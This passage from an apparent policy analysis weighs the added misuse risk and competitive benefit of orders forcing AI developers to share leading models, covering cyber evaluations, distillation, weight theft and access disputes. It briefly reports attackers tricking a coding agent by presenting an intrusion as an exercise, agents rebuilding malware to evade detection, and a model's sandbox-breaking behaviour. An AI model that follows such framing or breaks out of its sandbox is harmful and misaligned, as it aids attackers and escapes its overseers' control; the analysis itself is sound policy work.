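| 110 | No | No | Nothing |

A 20-point lead adds hazard only if the level of capability required for an attack falls within it. AISI's network results somewhat fit this pattern. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed rose by just over a third, from 16 to 22, but complete attacks went from none to 3 in 10. Such thresholds make it hard to predict the hazard from one model's lead. They are less of a problem for the general rule that greater capability means greater hazard, because there are many possible attacks with different requirements, and a larger lead is likely to include more of those thresholds.

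A firm may also lead only in tasks with commercial value, such as the office workflows at which Gemini did best. If one developer's model became irreplaceable for office work, opening access to it might help rivals greatly but be of almost no use to an attacker. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", with models doing well on hard tasks and failing at some simpler ones. Fort's results suggest this is also true within cybersecurity, because the ranking of models changed completely from task to task.

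But the disputes over Windsurf and Cursor were about models for coding, which takes skills close to those needed for hacking. A competition authority is therefore quite likely to receive a request for access to the kind of model for which a commercial lead comes with a lead in hazardous capabilities.

Finally, the attacker's main obstacle may be something a model can't supply. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a biological attack needs both a sound plan and successful laboratory work. A better model raises the chance of a sound plan from 30% to 90%, but only 5% of attackers can do the laboratory work. If the two chances are independent, the chance of a successful attack rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. That is an increase of 3 percentage points, compared with 60 if every attacker could do the laboratory work. If the few people with laboratory skills could already plan the attack, the model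 adds nothing. Access to materials could similarly limit both chemical and biological attacks. Such obstacles reduce the added risk but don't necessarily make it acceptable, since 3 extra points would matter greatly if one success could cause a pandemic.

Outside obstacles limit cyberattackers less, because the model can carry out much of the attack itself. The attacker may still need a way into the network and has to avoid its defenders, but doesn't need a laboratory or rare materials. The fourth premise therefore has its best support in cyber, especially for exploiting flaws and completing long attacks. In biology, the premise is plausible for some attackers, but the one trial with novices doesn't confirm it.

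### What would show that a leading model adds no hazard

An authority could reject the premise that greater capability means greater hazard for a particular model if people using the best open-weight model did just as well at the harmful task as people using the leading one. Both groups would need the same tools and budget, and the testers would have to remove the safeguards from both models. The test would also have to be hard enough to reveal a difference between the models. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-form tasks every time, so another model could match its score on those tasks and still be worse at harder ones.

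Failing to find a difference isn't enough, so the authority should decide in advance what increase in the success rate it would tolerate and require the whole confidence interval to fall below that limit. With completion rates like those in the novice trial, estimating the difference to within 2 percentage points would take about 1,100 people in each group. The baseline should also include open-weight models. Hong and colleagues compared AI with ordinary internet sources, so any benefit they had found might have been available from open-weight models as well. Even a precise estimate of zero difference would have applied only to models of that generation.

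Cyber tests are much cheaper to run in large numbers, so they could feasibly give a convincing result. If the best open-weight model completed AISI's simulated attacks as often as the leading closed model, including on defended networks, and was as good at exploiting difficult flaws, cyber risk would be little reason to keep the closed model from rivals. Kimi K3 was well short of that in July 2026. The authority would still need to assess biology separately, since a model with no lead in hacking could have a lead in biology.

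## What an order adds to existing access

The fifth premise is that an order gives people access they would otherwise lack, for long enough to matter. The duration depends on how long the developer's lead lasts and on court timetables, while the access an order adds depends on whom the developer already serves. An order to share a model that is far ahead and very dangerous can add almost no danger if the people an authority worries about can already buy the same access.

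The marginal risk of an order is therefore different from the marginal risk of a model. Let H₀ be the harm to expect in a year if nobody outside the company could use the model, H₁ the harm under the company's own access policy, and H₂ the harm once an order takes effect. Then

risk added by the developer = H₁ − H₀

risk added by the order = H₂ − H₁

In the invented example with 1,000 attackers, 30 attacks a year succeeded with the best open-weight model, 45 through a weakly guarded API and 50 with leaked weights. A developer that already sold such API access had added 15 attacks a year, and an order that led to a leak would add only 5 more. If the developer had withheld the model, all 20 additional attacks would come from the order. Refusing the order would not prevent the 15 attacks added by API access, so an authority worried about those would have to restrict the sale of that access.

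A duty to sell API access to one more customer adds even less risk, because the weights stay where they are and an attacker who wants the model doesn't need that customer's help. This is true no matter how far ahead the model is.

Attackers already use models on general sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian espionage, had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. None of these attackers needed a court order to get access to the models. Anthropic found no such misuse of its two most capable lines, Fable and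 Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. But it can report only what it detected, and it had sold Fable for less than three months by the end of that period.

### Who can use the leading models

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from general release but started a programme to let selected organisations use it for defence. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven outside launch partners included Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it did not plan a general release because it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

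In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that an attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements.

These grounds for admission have nothing to do with competition. Google was admitted even though it sells rival models, presumably because so many people depend on its software. A start-up with a coding tool and a few thousand users would probably fail the test. It would also struggle under an equal-treatment statute like the one Ramzanali and Rajan drafted, because it would have to show that it was similarly situated to Google or Cisco.

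Anthropic soon began selling most of the model's capabilities to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Anthropic has since continued to offer a general version alongside a restricted one. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company describing the September versions as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

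The November versions work the same way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that automated filters in Fable 5.2 block most biology research and tasks such as writing exploits. An older Opus model answers the blocked requests instead. The two versions have the same standard price.

For a company that makes office or coding tools, Fable is nearly as good as Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and Anthropic attributes the gap to the safeguards. An order to supply such a company with Mythos would add little of commercial value, and most of what it added would be hazardous. A security company differs because its business includes testing networks and writing exploits. It can apply to Anthropic's verification programme,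 which has had three levels of access since October, but Anthropic decides whom to accept.

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a court that ordered Anthropic to license the weights of Fable, a product on general sale, would in effect give the licensee Mythos too. The licensee could run the model without Anthropic's filters and train away any remaining tendency to refuse requests. The better the public version's safeguards work, the more such an order adds to existing access, because the safeguards have kept more of the hazardous capability from attackers.

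Published scores don't show how much an order would add to the access attackers already have. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions a footnote saying that Mythos was roughly level with Opus 5.5 on the company's other evaluations of this ability. But ordinary customers can't switch off Opus's safeguards, so the useful comparison would be between Mythos and the guarded models that an attacker can buy. Anthropic's results table gives no scores for those models on its cyber tests.

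OpenAI has also split access to its best model, GPT-6 Astra. It announced in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and the version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had already described selective access as a strategy that the leading developers were converging on. An order for equal access to Astra would add little if it covered only the version on sale. If it also covered the reserved capabilities, Astra would count as a withheld model for that part of the order. Under the statute that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted, OpenAI would have to rely on the security-risk exception to keep withholding those capabilities.

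### The European Commission's request

In 2026 the European Commission asked for access to withheld models for reasons of security rather than competition. OpenAI offered the EU access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model on 11 May (Tolomia, *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said access would let officials follow the model's deployment closely and address certain security concerns (MT Newswires, *OpenAI to Grant EU Regulators Access to Latest AI Model*, 2026). By then the Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic without reaching an agreement.

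Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic to make Mythos available in the EU (Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Within days, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The two sides then spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would get. Washington complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Mythos and Fable, though it later eased the restrictions.

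On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agency would not get Mythos 5.1, released nine days earlier. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

ENISA's access was about as safe as access to a withheld model can be. The only user was a public agency with a defensive purpose, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU sources* reported that the Commission's stated priority was a framework for secure access. The case is poor evidence of how a competition mandate would work, because ENISA doesn't compete with Anthropic and nobody ordered the company to supply it. But it does suggest two practical limits on such a mandate. Access took more than three months to arrange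 even after Anthropic had offered it, and by then the model was no longer the newest. American export controls can also stop a developer from supplying a European customer, whatever a European authority orders.

Paul Timmers, a former Commission official whom Schaefer quotes, raised an objection to Anthropic's delay that was closer to a competition complaint. He warned that selective distribution creates a bottleneck and could affect Europe's technological sovereignty. His concern was Europe's dependence on a few foreign suppliers, which ENISA's access to one model does little to change.

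### Three kinds of order

The added risk depends on what the order covers and on who could already use the model.

| Form of mandate | General-sale model | Withheld model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API access on equal terms | Very low. Attackers can already buy the same guarded service. | Low if a few vetted firms use the model themselves. High if they can offer it to the public without safeguards. |
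| Licence of the weights to named rivals | Low while the files stay secret. A leak gives attackers whatever the safeguards were blocking. | Low while the files stay secret. A leak gives attackers the model's whole advantage over their best existing tool. |
| Public release of the weights | High if the safeguards had been working, low if attackers could already get round them. | Very high. Everyone gets the full model, and nobody can take it back. |

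The added risk varies most when an order grants API access to a withheld model. Suppose an order gives ten rivals access for their own staff, and 5 of the 1,000 attackers get in with stolen keys. Their chance of success rises from 3% with the best open-weight model to 5% with the withheld one, which adds 0.1 successful attacks a year. If the rivals could instead build the unguarded model into products for the public, all 1,000 attackers might use it, and the order could add 20 successful attacks a year.

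Attackers can misuse a rival's product even when the rival is careful. Mediasat reports that in August 2026 hackers used Cursor's coding agent against seven companies by presenting a real intrusion as an exercise. An authority that ordered access to a withheld model would therefore have to regulate how rivals used it as well as which rivals received it.

The developer could help by keeping its own controls in place. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic monitors use across many requests to detect patterns of misuse, and is testing a system that runs this monitoring on data stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic has also begun to offer narrower access to Mythos 5.2. Claude Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed, but they cannot give it any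 task they like. An order could copy this arrangement, though it would be much more useful to a rival that wanted to check its own code than to one that wanted to sell a competing security product.

With licensed weights, the risk depends mainly on the chance of a leak. If five licensees each have a 2% chance of losing the files in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. If a leak would cause 20 additional attacks, the expected increase is therefore about 2, and if it would cause 5, the expected increase is about 0.5. The authority can reduce the risk by admitting fewer licensees or requiring better security, but each rival it leaves out reduces the benefit to competition.

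### Distillation through an API

The favourable cells in the table assume that a model's abilities stay behind its API. But a customer could distil some of them into an open-weight model, so an order for API access might help people who never had an account.

Developers disclosed large-scale distillation in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

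Anthropic later made a larger accusation in a letter to two American senators, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). It said that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September the company named more developers. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a story in The Hacker News, reports 151 million exchanges in an Alibaba operation aimed at the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The two Alibaba figures may cover different periods.

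The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much ability they transferred. Lawfare reports that Anthropic told the senators the campaign would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" cyber capabilities sooner. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that claim because the companies it accuses are competitors.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes. He points out that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which makes some of China's strongest models. Anthropic attributed almost 90 times as many to MiniMax. This is a weak reason to doubt that more copying reliably produces a better model, because the figures cover only the exchanges that one supplier detected, and DeepSeek may have chosen its questions well or relied on other sources.

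Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security, a law and security publication. It cites a Brookings Institution suggestion that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get so close with much less computing power. That is plausible, but the lag alone is not enough to distinguish the effect of distillation from that of good engineering.

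It is also uncertain whether distillation transfers hazardous abilities along with general ones. Discussing Kimi K3, The Decoder conjectured that a guarded API passes on little hacking ability. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to the model's strong coding and reasoning, and the MiniMax campaign targeted coding and tool use. A distiller could therefore gain some hacking ability without asking about hacking.

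A direct test would train one of two copies of an open-weight model on a closed model's answers, then compare the two copies on hacking tasks. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study questions of this kind, including whether safeguards survive distillation and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. Until this research is done, an authority has to allow for a wide range of possible results.

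For a general-sale model, much of this risk is already in H₁, because companies that can open 25,000 false accounts can get access without an order from a competition authority. Suppose, pessimistically, that distillation through mandated access made a rival's published model 1 point better. At the recent rate of progress of 14 points a year, people would have a free model of that quality about 26 days earlier than otherwise.

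Two things could make the effect larger. First, defences are improving. Anthropic says the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If that is right, illicit distillation will contribute less to H₁, and a rival with court-guaranteed access could become one of the best remaining routes. Second, an order may make it harder to close an account. Sokhansanj thinks copyright, patent and trade secret law are poorly suited to stopping distillation. A developer that suspects a customer therefore relies mainly on its terms of service and its power to cut the customer off. If the customer evades the block, computer-crime law may also help.

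OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over Cursor shows why that power matters to developers. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had acknowledged in court that his AI company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, adding that AI companies generally do this to one another. An access order could forbid training on the outputs and let the developer suspend an account on good evidence of a breach, subject to quick review. The rival could still build products on the model but would lose a cheap way of developing its own. This safeguard could also reduce competition, since Sokhansanj warns that giving developers broad rights to stop others from learning from their outputs will concentrate AI in a few companies.

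Distillation matters more when a model is withheld. Outsiders can't open false accounts for Mythos as they can for Opus, so H₁ contains much less copying of it. The vetted version also answers requests that the public filters block, so a rival with API access could collect the examples that distillers of Fable can't get. The table's low rating for vetted firms therefore holds only if the order excludes firms that publish open-weight models or gives the developer a way to check that they aren't training on the model's answers.

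### Theft and leaks without an order

Somebody might also steal the weights from the developer. Sokhansanj distinguishes this from distillation, in which the copier sees only the model's answers, not its weights. If theft would spread the model anyway, an order to license the weights would seem to add little.

How much it reduces the added risk depends on how likely the theft is. Let t be the chance that a thief takes the weights from the developer and publishes them within a year, and L the chance that a licensee leaks them in the same year. If the two are independent,

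added chance of a public leak = (1 − t) × L

With L at 10%, the order adds 9 percentage points if t is 10%, 5 points if t is 50% and 1 point if t is 90%. The order therefore adds little risk only if theft is close to certain. There is too little public evidence to estimate t reliably for any leading developer, and neither a company's claim that its security is good nor a critic's claim that it is hopeless should settle the matter.

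The formula applies only if the thief also publishes the weights. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep it for itself. Its own attacks would then belong in H₁, but criminals without access to the stolen copy would be no better off. A leak from a licensee might reach everyone, as happened with Meta's LLaMA 1. An authority should therefore estimate the effect of theft separately for states and for criminals.

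An order adds less risk if theft is very likely to happen anyway and to reach the same people, but the mere possibility of theft doesn't justify ignoring that risk. Even a sound estimate of t creates a bad incentive, because a developer with careless security would have a high t, and an order to license its weights would look safer than the same order against a careful competitor. An authority could avoid this by estimating t as if the developer took reasonable precautions. That would depart from a strict forecast of H₁, but the developer can improve its security, and regulators can require it to.

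Other developers may spread the capability by releasing their own models, without stealing anything. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many AI companies would have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. The prediction helped justify Anthropic's own programme, and a month later Kimi K3 was still well behind in cyber tests. But if the prediction proves right, an order for the weights of Mythos Preview taking effect in summer 2027 would add little to what attackers could already use. If the weights had leaked under an order taking effect in summer 2026, attackers would have had the capability most of a year sooner, while the organisations in Project Glasswing were still repairing the more than 10,000 serious flaws they had found by June.

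## Whether mandates matter most at the frontier

The sixth premise is that the gain to competition from a mandate, like the danger, is largest where a model is furthest ahead. Economic theory gives this some support, because competition should be weakest among the most capable models. The disputes so far support it less. Anthropic cut Windsurf off from models already on sale, OpenAI planned to do the same to Cursor but changed its mind, and both customers could turn to other models. A mandate to keep supplying models already on sale could bring much of the benefit expected from access mandates and add little danger.

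### Competition at and behind the frontier

The economic argument is that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, base it mainly on costs. Training a leading model is very expensive, but answering one more request costs little. If F is the cost of training, c the cost of doing one job for a customer and q the number of jobs, then

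average cost = F/q + c

Suppose customers want 10 billion jobs done and each costs 10 cents in computing. The training costs are also invented.

| Cost of training | Average cost with one developer | Average cost with two developers, each doing half the jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion, at the frontier | 20 cents | 30 cents |
| $50 million, behind the frontier | 10.5 cents | 11 cents |

A second developer at the frontier raises the average cost by half. Behind the frontier, the increase is about 5%, so the market can support many more firms. Vipra and Korinek identify other barriers at the frontier, including scarce talent, data and computing power. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where Meta and others were already giving models away in 2023.

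They worried most that a developer would extend its power over models to the products that other firms build with them. They proposed keeping the market open to new developers and perhaps regulating the most advanced developers much like public utilities, with equal access rights for customers and safety standards for the models.

The market has since become less lopsided. When Vipra and Korinek wrote, OpenAI was the clear leader. Menlo Ventures estimates that by the end of 2025 it had fallen to second place in business spending, and in September 2026 the two best closed models were only 2 points apart on Epoch AI's index. This is consistent with the theory, which allowed for a small group of leading developers as well as a single one. But when several suppliers have similarly capable models, an access order against one of them gives a rival little extra capability.

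Those suppliers are not fully independent of one another, though. Google sells its own models and, as Ramzanali and Rajan note, has invested billions in Anthropic. So has Microsoft, which according to AI Central also owns roughly 27% of OpenAI. An investor has slightly less reason to win over a customer turned away by a company it has invested in. Counting the leading developers may therefore overstate how hard they compete.

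Ramzanali and Rajan also reject the idea that frequent changes of leader solve the problem. They argue that the result might be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader collects a monopolist's rewards for a few months after a major release and then loses its place to the next. They think this could be worse for application makers than an ordinary monopoly, because early advantages grow quickly when technology changes fast. If models became better than people at improving models, a temporary leader might also become permanent.

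The evidence that short leads grow into lasting power is mixed so far. GPT-4 led for almost a year, longer than any model since, yet OpenAI's share of business spending fell from half to 27% over the following two years. Among consumers, ChatGPT kept far more users than Claude. Early leads may last where people stick with a familiar product. Most access disputes would involve companies, though, and leads may disappear where companies can compare models and switch.

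If serial monopolies exist, they are a reason to prefer a general rule to individual cases, because no authority could investigate and remedy a seven-week lead before it ended. Ramzanali and Rajan also object that antitrust litigation would require a separate case against each developer.

### The Windsurf and Cursor disputes

In both of the best-known disputes, the model had substitutes. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf in 2025, the start-up had annualised revenue of about $100 million and depended heavily on Claude. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports that some frustrated users left for competing tools. Anthropic said publicly that it had limited capacity and wanted to use it for lasting partnerships, and did not claim that Windsurf's access was dangerous.

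OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired the start-up's leaders, and Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought the rest. By January 2026, Windsurf had a different owner but much the same capability needs. It was offering more than 20 models, including Anthropic's, and its default model was based on Claude.

OpenAI's dispute with the coding tool Cursor also began with a change of owner. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI used a clause that let it cancel the contract after such a change. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI cited past breaches of contract by Musk's companies, including xAI's use of OpenAI's outputs for training. It also said it had a greater responsibility to ensure that customers used its upcoming model,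 Astra, within its terms.

Cursor's chief executive replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could also have kept using those models inside Cursor with their own OpenAI accounts. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that Anthropic had promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. On these facts, Cursor would have found it very hard to prove that it couldn't manage without OpenAI.

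European rules on switching between cloud services would not have helped Cursor either. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that the rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whose provider stops supplying them.

The cut-off never happened. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI extended access when the 12 November deadline arrived. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement covering the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies.

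The dispute gives the sixth premise some support. OpenAI had been willing to leave its existing models in Cursor until November but refused to supply future ones, and its December announcement emphasised Astra. Both companies evidently cared about the newest model. But much of a customer's loss in a sudden cut-off comes from having to switch, which doesn't depend on how far ahead the model is.

Suppose a coding company that was cut off from the leading model would spend $6 million switching suppliers and lose $1 million in sales for each point of capability it gave up. If the next-best model is 2 points behind, the cut-off costs $8 million, three quarters of it from switching. If the next-best model is 13 points behind, the cut-off costs $19 million. The benefit of preventing the cut-off rises with the lead, as the premise implies, but $6 million of it would exist even with no lead.

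A duty to give proper notice could provide some of that benefit without a duty to supply. Windsurf had five days to adapt, while OpenAI gave Cursor 11 weeks. If most of the harm comes from having to adapt quickly, a minimum notice period would help rivals whether or not the supplier had the best model on the market.

### The neutrality rule

Ramzanali and Rajan wrote their draft statute with cut-offs like Windsurf's in mind. Its ban on unreasonable discrimination would also cover favours to the developer's own businesses and to companies it has invested in. A developer could still charge more for faster or better service, provided it offered each tier on the open market.

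Some practices would be illegal in themselves. A developer could not:

- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once;
- bundle its model with a product that customers don't need in order to use it;
- favour affiliated companies when computing power is short;
- use private business information from a customer's application to compete with it.

Anthropic said it cut off Windsurf because of limited capacity. Under the statute's ban on favouring affiliates, that explanation would fail if Anthropic had taken capacity from Windsurf to favour its own coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan believe the statute would have prevented the cut-off.

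The duty would apply to any company that offers a model, with no need to prove that the company is dominant or its model indispensable, so it doesn't depend on the sixth premise. An application maker using a cheap, older model would have the same protection as one using the newest.

The exceptions deal with much of the safety objection. A developer would not have to serve companies controlled by a foreign adversary or those on federal sanctions, export-control or national-security lists. It could still comply with other laws and court orders. Another exception covers malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity and security incidents.

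The wording of that last exception needs correcting. Read literally, it means that nothing requires a developer to protect against such activity, when it should mean that a developer may refuse service to do so. The proposal's main text makes this intention clear by calling for exceptions for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. The draft also doesn't specify how strong the developer's evidence must be. A developer could use the exception against any rival if suspicion is enough, but requiring proof of a completed attack would make the exception available too late to prevent the attack.

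Distillation is a harder case because training a competing model on OpenAI's outputs may breach a contract without being illegal in the sense the draft seems to intend. OpenAI could argue that a customer whose owner has broken such terms before is not in the same position as other customers. A court might accept that, or it might require OpenAI to try stronger contract terms first, which is roughly how the two companies settled the matter in December.

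The statute would also require developers to publish their policies on denying service. An authority could then check a refusal against a policy written before the dispute, which gives some protection against invented safety concerns.

### Danger as a pretext

A dominant firm has an interest in calling its best product too dangerous to share. In the ProMarket analysis of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive programme for Mythos, Madhavi Singh writes that AI companies have a history of "crying wolf". OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as potentially too dangerous, but no large-scale harm followed its release. Singh also reports that some critics saw the secrecy around Mythos as marketing.

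Singh's main concern is the exclusion's effect on competition. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser but smaller browser makers could not, so Google's browser would be better protected when attackers obtained similar models. CrowdStrike, a large security company, had access that smaller security firms lacked. Singh also worries that partners would use Mythos to improve their commercial products as well as their defences.

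She suggests that the participants ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, a formal opinion on whether a planned collaboration would break antitrust law. The department could examine whether security reasons justify the limits on access and how long any exclusivity should last. It issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment.

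The Trump administration voiced a similar suspicion when AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. It called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The remark was about an agreement among leading developers and is not evidence that any of them invented a danger to avoid giving a rival access. Other enforcers have been less categorical. Perlman (2026) reports that a senior American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, and that Europe's top antitrust enforcer raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies.

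Some people go further and argue that competition itself makes AI safer. One reason, given by Vipra and Korinek, is that if much of the economy depends on one model, a single flaw can cause trouble in many places at once. But they also say that competitive pressure might lead developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety, while a concentrated market could let them give more weight to the risks. An order for API access mostly increases competition among products built on a model. An order to license weights would help new companies compete with the developer, so it is more likely both to reduce dependence on one model and to intensify any race between developers.

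Anthropic has a reasonable answer to the charge of pretext. It said it was withholding Mythos until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and two months later it began selling a version with safeguards to everyone. Withholding the model cost it sales. Anthropic also gave early access to Google, a major competitor, though Google's investment in Anthropic makes this less persuasive. The comparison with GPT-2 is also weak, because AISI's independent tests confirmed that Mythos was better at simulated attacks than earlier models.

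Some of Singh's objections have also weakened since April, because Anthropic has widened access to Mythos. But Anthropic now offers Claude Security, a restricted code scanner, and security companies that want to build competing scanners on Mythos need Anthropic's approval to use the model directly. The restricted product is safer than open access to Mythos, but it gives Anthropic a commercial reason to be slow with approvals.

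An authority trying to tell caution from exclusion would probably learn most from how the developer treats applicants that differ only in whether they compete with it. Suppose 40 companies with equally good security apply for a withheld model, and half of them are competitors. If the developer accepts 15 of the 20 competitors and 16 of the 20 others, security is a believable explanation for its refusals. If it accepts only 4 of the competitors and 16 of the others, security probably isn't the reason. The authority would need to separate competitors that train their own models from those that only build applications, because the developer has a better reason to be wary of companies that could use distilled answers in training.

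A developer's response to an offer of safeguards is also evidence of its motives. If it is worried about misuse rather than losing customers, it should become more willing to supply a rival that accepts monitoring, limits on use and outside audits. OpenAI's agreement with SpaceX is consistent with concern about misuse, since it came with stronger protections. But The Standard reports that the companies did not disclose the financial terms, so OpenAI may also have received a better price.

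Internal documents could reveal a developer's motive in some cases, especially if staff had recommended refusing access before anyone knew that the applicant was a competitor. But even proof of a selfish motive would not show that the model is safe, because a developer can exaggerate a danger to protect its market and still be right that the danger exists. The authority should trust that developer's own risk estimates less and commission independent tests. American courts don't have to determine motive when they judge a collaboration like Glasswing. AI Central explains that courts usually judge such collaborations by their effects on competition, whether or not the safety reasons are sincere.

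### The marginal benefit

An authority that counts only the added danger of an order should also count only the added benefit. If B₁ is the yearly benefit that customers and the public get from a model with the order, and B₀ the benefit they would get without it, then

marginal benefit = B₁ − B₀

The baseline B₀ includes every substitute, so a coding company that already uses the guarded version of a model gains much less from the withheld version than a security company does. The total usefulness of a withheld model is therefore a poor guide to the benefit of ordering access to it.

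The benefit of access can include preventing attacks. In the earlier invented example, an order gave ten rivals access to a withheld model for their own staff, and attackers with stolen keys added 0.1 successful attacks a year. If the ten rivals were security companies and used the model to prevent 4 successful attacks a year among their customers, the order would reduce successful attacks by 3.9 a year. Its marginal risk would then be negative, even though the model was far ahead of anything downloadable. An authority that counts the prevented attacks as reduced risk must not also count them as a benefit.

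The number of attacks the order would prevent depends on what defenders can already do. When Microsoft uses Mythos to fix a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the fix benefits, even if their security company has no access to the model. The order would help most where nobody with access is checking the code, such as in specialised software that a few hundred small firms use.

Like the risk, this benefit fades as other models improve. A security company that gets a withheld model a year late may be able to download one that is just as good. But a defender who uses early access to repair a flaw keeps the benefit of that repair, so early access can be worth more to defenders than the same months of access would be to a company that makes office tools.

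### When an order breaks even

An authority has to compare a fairly steady economic benefit with a small chance of severe harm. If an order is worth B dollars a year and the feared harm would cost D dollars, the order breaks even when it raises the yearly probability of that harm by

p = B / D

If B is $2 billion and D is $100 billion, both invented amounts, the order breaks even at an added yearly probability of 2%. For scale, Ramzanali and Rajan put business spending on access to AI models at $37 billion in 2025.

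The benefit and the added risk both vary with the type of order, so the break-even point does too. The figures below are also invented, and D is $100 billion throughout.

| Order | Benefit a year | Break-even probability | Added probability | Expected harm a year | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal API terms for a general-sale model | $2 billion | 2% | 0.05% | $0.05 billion | +$1.95 billion |
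| API access to a withheld model, for vetted rivals' own staff | $0.5 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% | $0.1 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| API access to a withheld model, which rivals may resell without safeguards | $2 billion | 2% | 5% | $5 billion | −$3 billion |
| Licence of a withheld model's weights to five rivals | $1 billion | 1% | 1% | $1 billion | 0 |
| Public release of a withheld model's weights | $4 billion | 4% | 10% | $10 billion | −$6 billion |

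The argument against mandates holds for orders that require public release or resale without safeguards. It does not hold for equal API terms, where the added probability would have to be 40 times higher before the order did more harm than good. It also does not hold for giving access to vetted rivals' own staff, and it would be weaker still if those rivals were defenders.

The expected costs and benefits of the licence are close. The 1% figure is based on the assumptions that there is a 10% chance that one of the five licensees leaks the weights and that a leak is as dangerous as a public release. If better security halved the chance of a leak, the licence would produce a net benefit of $0.5 billion. Whether an order to license weights is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the security of the companies that receive them, which a competition authority would need outside help to judge.

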